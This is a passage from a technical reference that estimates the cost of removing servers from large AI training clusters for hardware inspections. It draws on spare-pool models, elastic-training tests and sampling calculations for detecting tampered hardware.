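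The slow period that Reflection observed after restarts could increase the cost much more than any of these price differences. If it added the equivalent of 33 minutes of lost full-speed training to each stop, the cost per stop on reserved H100s would rise from $54,000 to about $234,000.

The inspected server's absence is cheap by comparison. Losing its eight H100s for 24 hours costs about $630 at the reserved price, or about $7,500 a week for 12 servers. Stopping the run separately for each of the 12 would add about $650,000, while removing them all in one stop would add $54,000.

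## Models of how many spare machines a run needs

A removal stops a run for only about ten minutes if a spare machine is ready. Whether one is ready depends on how many spares the operator has and how many are already replacing broken machines. Under Meta's planning assumptions, the spares a large cluster keeps for failures could also cover inspections of 1% of its racks each month, with almost no extra risk of running out. If inspectors removed every rack for a day each month, the run would be short of racks about half the time.

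### Meta's model of a 74,000-GPU cluster

Quirk and colleagues modeled a cluster with four zones of 256 racks. Each rack has 36 trays with two GPUs each, which makes 73,728 GPUs in total. Every zone has its own spares.

The failure rates and repair time are Meta's planning values from the previous section: one failure per tray every 20,000 hours, one rack-wide fault per rack every 10,000 hours, and 24 hours per repair. The two failure rates add up to about 5.1 failures per 1,000 eight-GPU servers per day, compared with 3.8 unexpected stops in Llama 3's training run and 6.5 failures on Meta's larger research cluster.

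The model is a continuous-time Markov chain, a system that moves at random between states at rates that depend only on its current state. Here the state is essentially the number of racks out of service in a zone. If ten racks are out, the number rises to 11 when another fails and drops to nine when technicians finish a repair. The failure and repair rates determine what share of the time the zone spends in each state. Whenever more racks are out than the zone has spares, the whole run has to wait for a repair.

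Quirk and colleagues combine this with the time lost to checkpoints and restarts to calculate the cluster's output, which they call goodput:

goodput = number of GPUs × effective training time × hardware gain × model gain

Effective training time here is a share of all GPU time in the cluster, including time when spares sit idle, so it is lower than the figures operators report for a single run. The hardware gain comes from giving working GPUs the electrical power that idle spares don't use. The model gain arises because large models train faster when more GPUs share the fast connections inside a rack.

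Meta checked the formulas against a Monte Carlo simulation of random sequences of failures and repairs. It used Arcadia, which models the performance of whole clusters instead of individual jobs, according to *Enabling AI Network Cross-Layer Design and Operations with Arcadia* (2026). The formulas and the simulation agreed on effective training time to within 1%. The formulas use a single average repair time, and they remained accurate when the simulation mixed quick automatic repairs with slower manual ones. Because the simulation used the same assumptions as the formulas, the agreement confirms the mathematics but not the failure rates.

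### Spare racks or spare trays

Quirk and colleagues compared six designs. The best two both connect 72 GPUs in a rack but keep their spares in different places.

| | Spare racks only | Spare trays in every rack, plus spare racks |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in use per working rack | 72 | 64 |
| Spare GPUs inside racks | None | 11.1% |
| Spare racks | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Effective training time | 68.8% | 68.5% |
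| Hardware gain | 1.000 | 1.034 |
| Model gain | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Goodput, in GPUs | 59,821 | 61,134 |

The first design has 22 spare racks per zone. If a single tray fails, its whole rack leaves the run and a spare rack takes over. In the second design, each rack has four spare trays, one of which can usually replace a failed tray. A zone then needs only about four spare racks, mostly for rack-wide faults.

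The second design has 2.2% more goodput according to the table, or 2.4% according to the slides that present the study. This lead comes from the hardware gain, since the design's effective training time is slightly lower. Using the spare trays for low-priority work, as Epoch AI suggests, would probably lose some of that gain because the trays would then need their own share of the power.

In both designs, the cluster loses almost a third of its GPU time. With spare racks only, the idle spares account for 8.6 percentage points of that loss. Interruptions account for most of the rest, because something fails about every half hour and the run loses about nine minutes each time.

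The best design also depends on how reliable the hardware is and how quickly technicians repair it. Spare trays become more attractive when failures are frequent and repairs are slow. Before Quirk and colleagues added the hardware gain and placement rules to their model, the best design it produced for Meta's cluster was spare racks alone.

### How placement rules strand capacity

A training job can't use an arbitrary number of racks. Some of the communication between GPUs is so heavy that it has to stay inside a rack, and some groups of replicas may have to stay inside a zone. The number of working racks in a zone must therefore be a multiple of the group size:

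racks in the zone − racks not working = whole number × group size

Suppose a job can only use racks in groups of 16, and a zone of 256 racks needs at least 22 spares. This leaves 234 racks, but the job can use at most 224 of them, since that is the largest multiple of 16 that fits. The other ten racks are stranded, meaning that the job can't use them and the zone doesn't need them as spares.

Splitting each rack into two blocks of 36 GPUs reduces the spares from 8.6% to 4.7%, because a failed tray takes only half as many GPUs out of the run. But Quirk and colleagues found that placement rules can strand about as much capacity as this saves. Effective training time was slightly lower with the smaller blocks, at 68.0%, and the model gain was also smaller.

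The job can't train on all the stranded racks at once, but any one of them could replace a rack that is out for inspection. In the example with groups of 16, inspectors could have up to ten racks out at once without using the spares that the zone needs for failures. An operator could therefore check for stranded racks before buying spares for inspections.

### How inspections add to the load

Meta's planning values also support an estimate of how many spares inspections would use. The calculation is this reference's own and starts with the design that has only spare racks.

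A rack fails whenever one of its 36 trays fails or it has a rack-wide fault:

failures per rack per hour = 36 ÷ 20,000 + 1 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0019, or one every 526 hours

share of time out for repair = 24 ÷ (526 + 24) = 4.4%

racks out per zone = 256 × 4.4% = about 11

The zone has 22 spare racks, twice the average number it needs, because failures don't arrive evenly. If racks fail independently, more than 22 are out about 0.1% of the time. The run needs all four zones, so it is short of racks about 0.4% of the time. That would mean a wait of just under two hours roughly every 20 days.

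Inspections take further racks out. If each one lasts 24 hours and a month has 720 hours, then

racks out for inspection = racks inspected per month × 24 ÷ 720

Inspecting 1% of the racks, or 2.56 per zone, adds an average of 0.09 racks. Inspecting all 256 adds 8.5.

| Racks inspected per zone each month | Average number out for inspection | Average number out in total | Time the run is short of racks |
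|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.2 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 0.09 | 11.2 | 0.4% |
| 26% | 2.2 | 13.3 | 2% |
| All | 8.5 | 19.3 | About 50% |

*Own calculation from Meta's planning values, with 22 spare racks per zone, independent failures and inspections spread evenly over the month. The last column does not include the stops needed to swap racks.*

The 26% comes from the sampling rule, which requires inspecting about 265 of the 1,024 racks, or 66 per zone, for a 95% chance of catching an owner who has tampered with 1% of the racks. Inspecting that many every month would increase the time the run spends waiting for racks from about three hours a month to 14.

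Inspecting every rack would take out about 19 racks per zone on average, leaving only three of the zone's 22 spares. Ordinary bad luck would use those up, and a shortage in any one of the four zones stops the whole run. To get back to 0.4%, each zone would need about 30 spare racks instead of 22. The additional racks across all four zones come to 2,304 GPUs, or 3% of the cluster.

A 24-hour inspection of a whole rack would also require a team. Under Shavit's planning assumption of two hours per chip, one person would need 144 hours to examine 72 accelerators. Eight people working in parallel would need 18 hours, leaving six hours to test the rack and put it back.

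The result is sensitive to the failure rate. If racks failed twice as often, about 21 per zone would be out for repair at any time, and 22 spares would barely be enough even without inspections. Failures are most frequent in a cluster's first months, so that is a bad time for extensive inspections unless the operator has extra spares.

### Why removing racks together strains the pool

The average number of racks out for inspection doesn't show how many are out at once. Suppose inspectors examine 12 racks in one zone during a month. If they take them one after another, the average is 0.4 racks and the peak is one. If they take all 12 on the same morning, the average is still 0.4, but the zone needs 12 spares when it typically has about 11 free. The run would be short of racks about half the time that day.

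Removing racks in batches also reduces the time the run is stopped, so the best batch size balances that saving against the risk of running short of racks. Removing three racks per zone in one batch would still be fairly safe, with about a 3% chance that the run is short of racks at any given time that day.

Inspectors could reduce the risk further by letting the operator postpone a batch when few spares are free. Meta has a similar rule for its own maintenance. It keeps one reserve of machines for planned maintenance and another for failures, and its software stops taking machines out if either reserve runs low. But an operator with something to hide could falsely claim to be short of spares, so inspectors would have to be able to count the free spares themselves, and the agreement would need to limit how long the operator could delay.

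### Spare trays and sealed racks

If every rack has its own spare trays, the size of the unit that inspectors remove matters even more. Each rack has four spares and an average of only 0.04 trays out for repair, so removing one tray for inspection almost never exhausts the spares. Even if inspectors examined all 36 trays in every rack each month, for 24 hours each, only 1.2 trays per rack would be out on average. Staffing would limit inspections long before the supply of spare trays did, because spending two hours on each of 73,728 GPUs would take about 147,000 hours of work a month.

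The same design works poorly if inspectors have to remove whole racks, for example because each rack is sealed. The spare trays don't help in that case, and the zone has only about four spare racks. Rack-wide faults keep an average of 0.6 racks out. Inspecting 26% of the racks each month would take out another 2.2 on average, and the run would be short of racks about 16% of the time, compared with 2% in the design with 22 spare racks. If inspectors took every rack for a day each month, inspection alone would keep an average of more than eight racks out, twice as many as the zone could replace.

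An agreement that puts seals around racks could therefore require operators to hold spare racks instead of spare trays. By Meta's figures, this would lose about 2% of goodput, which is a further reason to seal trays rather than racks.

### Google's cubes and optical switches

Google builds its clusters from cubes of 64 TPUs. Optical switches with tiny movable mirrors connect the cubes, and software can change these connections. A healthy cube can therefore replace a missing one anywhere in the cluster, even if the two are in different rows of the building.

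Google has used spare cubes for planned work since at least its first Gemini models. *Gemini* (2023) describes how Google trained Gemini Ultra on clusters of 4,096 TPUs and kept a few cubes in each cluster as hot spares and for rolling maintenance. The switches could rearrange the cubes in about ten seconds. Google also tested idle machines and hot spares to find chips that silently produced wrong results. An inspector could use the spares in much the same way, removing one cube at a time while a spare took over its work.

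*Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in the generation of TPUs behind Gemini Ultra, 0.08% of the four-chip machines failed each day, or about 0.8 machines in a cluster of 4,096 chips. Each failure took one of the cluster's 64 cubes out of service, but the switches kept availability high for jobs that used up to about 50 cubes. In Google's previous generation, which had fixed wiring, availability dropped steeply for jobs that needed 1,024 chips. A job on 1,024 machines would need each machine to be available 99.9% of the time without the switches, but only 99% with them. The switches and their optical fiber accounted for less than 5% of the cluster's capital cost.

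*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the approach has grown. A cluster of Ironwood chips, which Google introduced in 2025, has 144 cubes, or 9,216 chips. It can run four jobs of 32 cubes each with 16 cubes in reserve. When tests find a defective chip, the switches take it out of production immediately and technicians repair it later.

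Jouppi and colleagues argue that spare cubes are more flexible than spares inside racks. An operator can change the number of spare cubes after seeing how reliable the hardware is, whereas the number of spare chips in a rack is fixed when the rack is built. This would also help with inspections, because an operator could set more cubes aside when an agreement came into force and return them to training if inspectors later came less often. Meta's study reaches a different conclusion for GPUs, but it compares racks with fixed internal wiring and counts the benefit of redistributing power. Google's overview doesn't include a comparable calculation.

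Google Cloud's *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs* (Vasudev and Pichika, 2026) estimates how many cubes a customer can count on, using a binomial model that treats each cube as working or not working independently of the others. It finds that at least 130 of an Ironwood cluster's 144 cubes are available 95% of the month, and that a customer should plan on 125 for 99%. A binomial model that gives 130 cubes at 95% would give 127 or 128 at 99%, so Google may have added a safety margin or seen outages that affect several cubes at once.

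The same calculation as for Meta's cluster shows that if inspectors examined every cube for 24 hours once a month, an average of 144 × 24 ÷ 720 = 4.8 cubes would be out. A run planned for 130 cubes has 14 in reserve, and failures would already use most of them at times. If the operator planned for 125 cubes instead, the run would use about 4% fewer chips, and it would still have 14 cubes in reserve for failures while inspectors had five out. Inspecting 1% of the cubes each month would take out an average of 0.05 cubes.

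An inspector who removes one four-chip machine also takes the other 60 chips in its cube out of a large run, because a cube can take part only if all 64 chips and the links between them work. Vasudev and Pichika note that customers can still use the working part of such a cube, and the reserve cubes, for smaller jobs.

The run still has to stop, even with the switches. ServeTheHome reports that a system built on Google's newest training chip, the TPU 8t, drops a bad chip, assigns a spare and then restores the run from a checkpoint. A planned removal would presumably follow the same steps. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Google gives a target for the chip of more than 97% goodput, which it defines as useful, productive computing time.

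### When more spares stop helping

*TrainMover* reports that Alibaba keeps 6% of its GPUs in reserve and that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in a cluster of 24,000, though the other 8,000 were not necessarily all spares. ByteDance's 99% rule for standby machines is based on a binomial model like Google's.

Once the pool of spare machines is large enough, adding more brings little benefit. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) simulated a job on 4,096 servers with a pool of up to 96 extra servers and at least 200 others busy with other work. Calling in a busy server took 20 minutes by default. The simulations showed no benefit from having more than 4,160 servers in the main pool, which is 64 (1.6%) more than the job needs. (The paper gives this surplus as 32, but its recommended pool size implies 64.) A longer restart time lengthened training much more than a smaller pool did.

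The parameters were hypothetical, and Pattabiraman and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for other clusters. The simulation still suggests that an operator with enough spares would do better to spend money on faster restarts. The 20-minute wait for a busy server would not apply to a planned removal, because the operator can free the server beforehand.

### Who pays for the spares

If inspections are rare, the operator can use the spares it already has. In Meta's cluster, inspecting 1% of the racks each month takes about ten racks out of service for a day each, a total of 17,700 GPU-hours. At $5.02 an hour, the median price of a reserved B300, those hours are worth about $89,000. The operator would lose whatever work the spares would otherwise have done.

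The operator also has less protection against failures while a rack is away. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, a restart there that needs more machines than are on standby has to wait until all the additional ones have set up their software. *TrainMover* estimates that on 32,000 GPUs, a single prepared standby machine that shortens each recovery from 4.45 minutes to 20 seconds is worth as much as 2,400 additional GPUs. Using the last prepared machine for an inspection could therefore lose the operator far more computing time than that machine would provide.

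Frequent inspections would add the cost of more spares. The 2,304 GPUs that Meta's cluster would need for monthly inspections of every rack would cost about $8.3 million a month at the same rental price, less any income from using them for other work. An agreement could require the operator to keep a separate reserve for inspections, as Meta does for maintenance. Inspections would then not use up the machines that protect the run from failures, and the parties could see what the reserve costs and negotiate who pays for it.

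## Tests of training that continues with machines missing

The estimates so far assume that removing a server stops the whole run for about ten minutes. Elastic training can shorten the stop to tens of seconds. Google used it in production to train Gemini 2.5, and Meta tested its own version on about 98,000 GPUs. Researchers have built faster methods but tested them on at most 512 GPUs. The main drawback for inspections is that the simpler designs drop thousands of healthy accelerators from the run when one server is missing.

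### How a replica leaves and rejoins in Meta's design

In the design that Salpekar and colleagues tested, replicas communicate with each other only to exchange gradients, so if one disappears, the others have to repair only that exchange.

If a server in one of 12 replicas fails, the other 11 wait for that replica's gradients until a 60-second timeout expires, then reconnect without it. Some of their GPUs may have finished exchanging gradients for that step while others have not, so each replica checks all of its own GPUs. If all have finished, the replica updates its model and starts the next step. Otherwise it discards the gradients and repeats the step. The 11 replicas then continue with a twelfth less data per step while the operator replaces the failed server and restarts its replica.

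Rejoining is harder because the other replicas normally keep training while the restarted one copies the model, so its copy is out of date by the time it finishes. Meta's solution is for the returning replica to contribute a gradient of zero to the step it misses while copying. For example, it copies the model as it stood after step 99 while the other 11 replicas train step 100. At the end of the step, its zero gradient leaves the total unchanged, and it receives the combined gradients of the other 11 and applies them to its copy as they do. All 12 copies are then identical, and the replica trains normally from step 101.

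This avoids a delay only if the copying takes less than one step, which is about 20 seconds. Each returning GPU therefore fetches its part of the model directly from a healthy counterpart, and the system spreads the requests over all the healthy replicas.

Meta had to write its own software for the gradient exchange. NVIDIA's standard library runs mostly on the GPU, which is poorly suited to tasks such as adding and dropping members. An earlier Meta prototype had to reboot every machine after a failure. In the new version, the CPU manages the connections and the GPU moves the data, at about the same speed as NVIDIA's library.

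### The test on 98,000 GPUs

Meta ran the test on 98,304 H100 GPUs in four buildings, training a model with several trillion parameters. With all 12 replicas present, each GPU worked as fast as it did without the new system for dropping replicas.

When Meta shut down one replica, training stopped for about three minutes. The engineers had expected about half that: 60 seconds for the timeout, a few seconds to reconnect and 20 seconds to repeat the step. A mechanism that smooths swings in power use added 45 seconds, and a software bug added another 45. Meta later fixed the bug and found a way to avoid the power delay. It expected the stop to fall to about 90 seconds but had not yet rerun the test.

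The other 11 replicas then continued at full speed. When the twelfth rejoined, training stopped again for about 100 seconds. This was because the first step after a restart was slow, and because Meta had chosen to let the healthy replicas wait for a limited time while the returning one was still copying, instead of having it join a step later.

Salpekar and colleagues calculate that the new design raises effective training time from 44% to 80% if a failure occurs every 18 minutes. They assume that repairing a replica takes ten minutes, during which all training stops for three minutes and 11 of the 12 replicas train for the other seven:

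(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%

(The paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12, but that would give 68%.)

The calculation assumes three minutes of standstill per failure, but the two measured stops total almost five minutes. Using the measured stops in the same calculation gives an effective training time of 71%. The two fixes should cut the total to just over three minutes, which would raise effective training time to 78%. If failures come every 50 minutes, the new design's effective training time is about 90% with the measured stops and 92% with the fixes, compared with 80% for full restarts.

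### Whether missing replicas harm the model

While a replica is away, each step uses less data than planned, which could in principle make the finished model worse. Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 256 GPUs, training models with three billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens (word fragments) and removing replicas after the first 200 billion. In the harshest setting, three replicas were removed together twice in every 11,000 steps, for 4,000 steps each time, so the run was short of replicas for up to 73% of those steps.

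Over the whole run, the results were indistinguishable from those of undisturbed training, in predicting text and on separate evaluation sets for coding, reasoning, math and general text. Progress fluctuated somewhat after replicas disappeared, more so when three did, but returned to the level of the undisturbed run. Salpekar and colleagues reduced the fluctuation by scaling updates to the model by the square root of the share of replicas present.

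At 20 seconds a step, 4,000 steps take 22 hours, about as long as the 21-hour inspection estimated earlier. The experiments therefore cover enough steps to include even the case where a replica has to wait for its inspected server to come back.

The results may not carry over to frontier models. The test models had roughly a thousandth as many active parameters as the model in the full-scale test and, unlike that model, used only some of their parameters for each token. Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolating is questionable, but argue that almost nobody can afford repeated experiments at full scale and that developers routinely choose training settings on small models and apply them to large ones. Their full-scale run progressed as expected but was too short to reveal a lasting effect. Still, a few inspections a week would disturb a run far less than the harshest setting tested,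 so lasting harm seems unlikely.

### Gemini 2.5 in production

Google's evidence is stronger because it comes from a complete production run. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes training on several clusters of 8,960 TPUs each, spread over multiple data centers, with hardware failures several times an hour. After a failure, the software continued training without the affected "slice", a fixed group of chips. Each interruption led to tens of seconds of lost training time, compared with ten minutes or more when a run waits for healthy machines. While a slice was recovering, the run kept about 97% of its throughput, which suggests that a slice held about 3% of the chips.

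The chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. Google attributes about half of the remaining 6.6% to these reconfigurations and half to rare cases in which elastic training failed. An operator planning inspections should therefore allow for about twice the time lost to smooth removals, unless planned removals turn out to fail less often.

About 4.5% of the steps were replays or rollbacks that engineers used to debug the model. Excluding these repeated steps leaves an effective training time of about 89%.

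These figures also suggest that a few inspections would have added little to the interruptions. Reconfigurations took up 3.3% of the time, or two minutes an hour. If each lasted 30 seconds, there were about four an hour, or 96 a day, so one inspection a day would have increased the number of interruptions by about 1%. If each reconfiguration had taken ten minutes, the run would have lost 40 minutes of every hour.

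Google's system also looks for chips that silently miscalculate. If a step produces suspicious values, the system immediately repeats it and compares intermediate results from each chip. This identifies faulty chips within a few minutes, whereas on earlier runs it could take many hours. A run would therefore lose much less work if an inspected server came back with such a fault.

Other operators may find Google's approach hard to copy. Google says both improvements were relatively simple to build because a single program controls all its chips, which isn't how most GPU clusters work.

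### Decoupled DiLoCo

In Google's production system, all chips still pause briefly while the software removes a slice. Decoupled DiLoCo divides the chips into groups called learners, which train independently, so the pause affects only one learner.

In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, each learner shares one of 24 fragments of its model at every step, so it shares the whole model once every 24 steps. A coordinating program running on CPUs combines the fragments from whichever learners are present and sends the result back. A learner that was away only briefly resumes with a slightly outdated model and receives the missing updates in the normal cycle. After a longer absence, it copies the model from another learner, which keeps training during the copy.

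The figures for how well training with machines missing works at scale come from simulations. They measure goodput, which the paper defines as the share of the cluster's time spent on useful steps, and which falls when chips are missing.

| Simulated chips | Time between failures | No elastic training | Elastic training | Eight learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 3.5 minutes | 72% | 88% | 98% |
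| 1.2 million | 26 seconds | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 13 seconds | 18% | 40% | 80% |

*Goodput from the paper. The times between failures are this reference's own calculation from the paper's assumption that each chip fails once a year.*

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, compares 88% with 27%. For an operator who already uses elastic training, the relevant comparison is between 88% and 58%.

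Even that gap depends on a very high failure rate. One failure per chip per year is about 22 per 1,000 eight-chip servers per day, almost six times the rate of unexpected stops in Llama 3's training. The paper's rule of thumb, that eight learners have about the same goodput as a single learner with an eighth of the chips, allows an estimate for more ordinary conditions. In the simulation, a cluster of about 29,000 chips has a failure every 18 minutes. The rule equates a single learner of that size to eight learners with 233,000 chips in total. The paper reports goodput for eight learners of 98% at 150,000 chips and 96% at 300,000, so ordinary elastic training should reach about 97% with a failure every 18 minutes. Splitting the cluster could then add at most three percentage points. However, the simulation assumes pauses of tens of seconds, so the gain would be larger with stops as long as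 Meta's.

The real training runs tested how well the models learned. The team used on the order of a thousand chips and reduced the data in each step to match failures simulated for a much larger cluster. A five-billion-parameter model trained this way, with failures simulated for 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.6 on vision benchmarks. The same model trained conventionally without failures averaged 70.1 and 58.7. A smaller model did slightly worse with 16 learners than with eight.

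The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with learners in four regions of the United States, about as fast as with all the learners in one place. The run showed that learners can work over slow connections, but it didn't test removing machines.

An operator would gain little by switching from ordinary elastic training to Decoupled DiLoCo for inspections alone. A 30-second pause of 100,000 accelerators wastes 833 accelerator-hours. If only one of eight learners pauses, the waste falls to 104 accelerator-hours. At the reserved H100 price used earlier, the difference is worth about $2,400 per pause.

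### Using advance notice

Meta and Google designed these systems for unexpected failures, so a planned removal should cause less delay.

In Meta's design, if a replica left between two steps, the others would avoid the 60-second timeout and wouldn't have to repeat a step. With the two fixes in place, they would lose only the few seconds needed to reconnect. The 100-second stop when the replica rejoined would be the longer delay, and Meta could shorten it by having the replica join a step later if it wasn't ready.

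*LiveR* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for changes announced in advance. While the current machines keep training, the system sets up the connections for the next set of machines in the background. New machines start their software and compile their code using a mock network that responds immediately, so they don't hold up the others. Training pauses only while the GPUs pass the model's state directly to one another and switch to the new connections.

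The test trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs for 24 hours, during which the number of GPUs changed 47 times. The pauses totaled about seven minutes, or nine seconds per change, compared with more than 130 minutes for ordinary restarts. Goodput was 99.5% instead of 91%. Background preparation took less than a minute per change, and step times varied by only 0.28% during it. In a separate check on a smaller model, the parameters after a change exactly matched those from a run without one.

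Liu and colleagues simulated a larger model on 1,024 GPUs and got a pause of 11 seconds instead of 565. They had calibrated the simulation on the 32 real GPUs, and it matched them to within 5%, but that doesn't confirm its accuracy on a cluster 32 times as large.

If an 11-second pause were possible on 100,000 accelerators, a removal would waste about 306 accelerator-hours, less than 2% of what a full restart would waste. The simulated preparation time for 1,024 GPUs was 90 to 150 seconds, so inspectors would need to give only a few minutes' notice. The chosen server would have to keep running during the preparation and transfer, because LiveR falls back on a checkpoint if a machine disappears without warning.

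LiveR can also continue with fewer machines. *PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the run at full size by swapping a spare server into the running job. Each server keeps a copy of part of another server's training state in memory and updates it at every step, so the run repeats at most one step. On up to 512 GPUs, training resumed about 40 seconds after a failure. A planned swap should be faster because there is no failure to detect.

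Systems like these can slow training even when nobody removes a machine. *FailBench* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026) compared eight such mechanisms on eight GPUs. Keeping copies of the training state in memory slowed training by 3.7% to 176%, depending on how the software divided the model among the GPUs. Xie and colleagues report no measurable slowdown, so careful design can apparently avoid this. But an operator should check, because even a 1% slowdown on 100,000 accelerators wastes 24,000 accelerator-hours a day, more than a full ten-minute restart does. Elastic training with that much overhead would not be worth adopting just for a daily inspection.

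Aljbab and Barrak also found that throughput can be misleading. One method processed 17.9% more samples after losing a worker, but the model didn't learn detectably faster than in a comparison run without the fault.

### One server or a thousand

In Meta's design, removing one server also idles the other 1,023 in its replica. The computing capacity lost depends on how many servers idle together and on whether the operator has a spare.

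| Method | Accelerators that leave together | Loss with a spare ready | Loss without a spare, 24-hour absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full restart | All 98,304 | 16,400 | 2.4 million |
| Meta's replicas | 8,192 | 4,200 | 200,000 |
| Slices like Google's | About 2,950 | 1,300 | 72,000 |

*Own calculation, in accelerator-hours, for removing one server from 98,304 accelerators. It assumes ten minutes to restart the run or rebuild the missing group. For Meta, it assumes stops of 5 seconds on leaving and 100 seconds on rejoining, and for Google, 30 seconds in total and slices of 3%.*

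Spares remain important because one removal under elastic training with no spare loses about 12 times as much training progress as a full restart with a spare.

Removing several servers together also helps less than it does with full restarts. Twelve servers chosen at random would belong to about eight replicas on average, so only about four of the run's 12 replicas would keep training. Removing the servers one at a time would lose about 51,000 accelerator-hours. Removing them together would lose about 13,500, not much less than the 16,400 lost in a single full restart, so an operator who wants to remove many servers at once may as well restart the whole run.

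Smaller replicas would reduce the loss, but each replica has to hold the complete training state, so smaller ones leave less memory free on each GPU. Meta has settled on 10 to 20 replicas and moves part of the state to the CPU's memory to free space on the GPUs.

*ElasWave* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids dropping a whole replica when one of its servers fails. The system divides the failed server's work among servers that hold the same part of the model in other replicas. It then shifts some of the model's layers between servers to even out the load and raises the clock speed of any group that still lags.

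The tests used 96 Huawei processors in 12 servers. For the largest model, each replica took up four servers, so dropping the replica of one failed server also idled three healthy ones. ElasWave's throughput was 60% higher than that of TorchFT, an existing tool that drops whole replicas. Using 11 servers instead of 8 explains a lead of at most 38%, and the higher clock speeds may account for some of the rest. The advantage disappeared when the number of lost processors was a whole multiple of the replica size, because dropping whole replicas then idled no healthy machines.

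If the same approach worked on Meta's cluster, removing a server for 24 hours would lose little more than that server's own 192 accelerator-hours, plus short pauses, instead of 200,000. But the test cluster was only about a thousandth the size of Meta's.

### How much each kind of evidence supports

| Kind of evidence | System | Scale | Time lost to each interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | *Gemini 2.5* | Several clusters of 8,960 TPUs | Tens of seconds, plus rare longer failures |
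| Full-scale test, run once | Salpekar and colleagues | 98,304 GPUs | 3 minutes on leaving, 100 seconds on rejoining |
| Small test | Xie and colleagues (PHOENIX) | Up to 512 GPUs | About 40 seconds |
| Small test, planned changes | Liu and colleagues (LiveR) | 32 GPUs | About 9 seconds |
| Simulation, planned changes | Liu and colleagues (LiveR) | 1,024 GPUs | 11 seconds |

Google's run is the best evidence that a large, real training run can lose a group of machines and continue within a minute. Of these tests, only Meta's used about 100,000 accelerators. Meta's engineers knew their system well, but the stop took twice as long as they expected, partly because the power-smoothing mechanism reacted when all the GPUs stalled at once. Tests on a few dozen GPUs are unlikely to reveal such problems.

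Simulation can still be useful for individual parts of a system. Before the GPUs were available, Meta used CPUs to simulate a cluster of 100,000 GPUs and found that the replicas would need nine seconds to agree on which of them were healthy. Engineers reduced this to 0.7 seconds, and the step later took the same time on the real cluster.

It therefore seems reasonable to assume that a planned removal from a run on 100,000 accelerators today would stop training for one to three minutes in total, if the operator has mature elastic training. A stop of ten seconds may be possible, but only small tests and a simulation support it.

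### Reinforcement learning

After the main phase of training, developers improve models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. *Gemini 2.5* reports that Google has significantly increased the computing power it devotes to this phase. This phase is easier to interrupt than the main one, because many of the machines only run the model to generate attempts and don't help update it.

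*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the difference with an example of 512 GPUs. Machines that generate or score attempts hold no training state, so if one fails, it only has to reload the model, which takes less than a minute. The machines that update the model still need checkpoints. The guide's figures are illustrative, not measured, and the failure rate it assumes is at least seven times that of Meta's larger research cluster.

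When a generating machine disappears, the main loss is its unfinished work. Attempts at difficult tasks can be long, and if the machines that update the model have to wait for all of them, one lost attempt can delay the whole step. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes a system that restarts only the failed part of the job and keeps the attempts already under way. *Belayer* (2026) keeps a second copy of the generating software ready to take over and can resume an answer partway through. In its tests, resuming answers reduced the increase in training time by a further 3.46%. Those tests used software failures, so they don't measure how long it takes to replace a physical server.

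For a planned removal, the operator could stop sending new tasks to the chosen server and wait for it to finish its current ones. The run would then lose little more than that server's output.

Random inspections would also select some of the machines that update the model. If a quarter of the servers did this work, about a quarter of removals would interrupt it. Inspectors could not exempt these machines, because an owner could then hide tampered servers among them. The operator could replace each one removed with a generating server, which would need new software and a copy of the training state. The generating servers would be a large pool of spares that do useful work in the meantime.

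## Inspection rates a multi-month run could absorb

A 100-day training run on 100,000 accelerators could give up one server a day to inspectors and finish about 17 hours late, provided a spare is ready every time. If inspectors instead took 20 servers at once each week, the run would finish two and a half hours late, and they would have a 95% chance of catching an owner who had tampered with 1% of the servers. Both estimates assume ten-minute stops and, like all the figures for this run, are calculated from published restart times, failure rates and spare pools.

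### What a slowdown budget buys

A 100-day run lasts 144,000 minutes. If inspections can stop it for 1% of that time, they have 1,440 minutes, enough for 144 stops of ten minutes each. How much inspectors learn from those stops depends on how many servers they remove each time.

| Budget | Delay | Ten-minute stops | Value of lost time | Chance of detection, 1 server per stop | Chance of detection, 20 servers per stop |
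|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.4 hours | 14 | $0.8 million | 13% | 94% |
| 1% | 1 day | 144 | $7.8 million | 76% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5 days | 720 | $39 million | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

*Own calculation for 12,500 servers, of which the owner has tampered with 1%, and examinations that never miss. The value uses the reserved H100 price of $3.26 an hour.*

The two larger budgets are close to what Petrie and Aarne consider a significant burden in ordinary circumstances and under regulation.

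In a 2026 draft, Cankaya proposes recording network traffic instead of trusting the chips. He wants the added verification equipment to cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the price of the AI hardware it monitors. This is his estimate of what governments and companies would accept, and it excludes lost training time, which his scheme could also cause. One optional test fills the memory of a group of accelerators with random data to prove that they hold nothing else. It takes tens of minutes, or hours if it includes the solid-state drives. In a synchronous run, a 30-minute test of any group would use as much of the allowed slowdown as three removals.

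A percentage of hardware cost is hard to compare with a percentage of training time. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI that a generation of accelerators remains useful for frontier development until 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation launches. One day of standstill is 1% of a 100-day run but less than 0.1% of that useful life. But if every run on the cluster loses 1% of its time, the owner loses 1% of what the hardware can do over its useful life.

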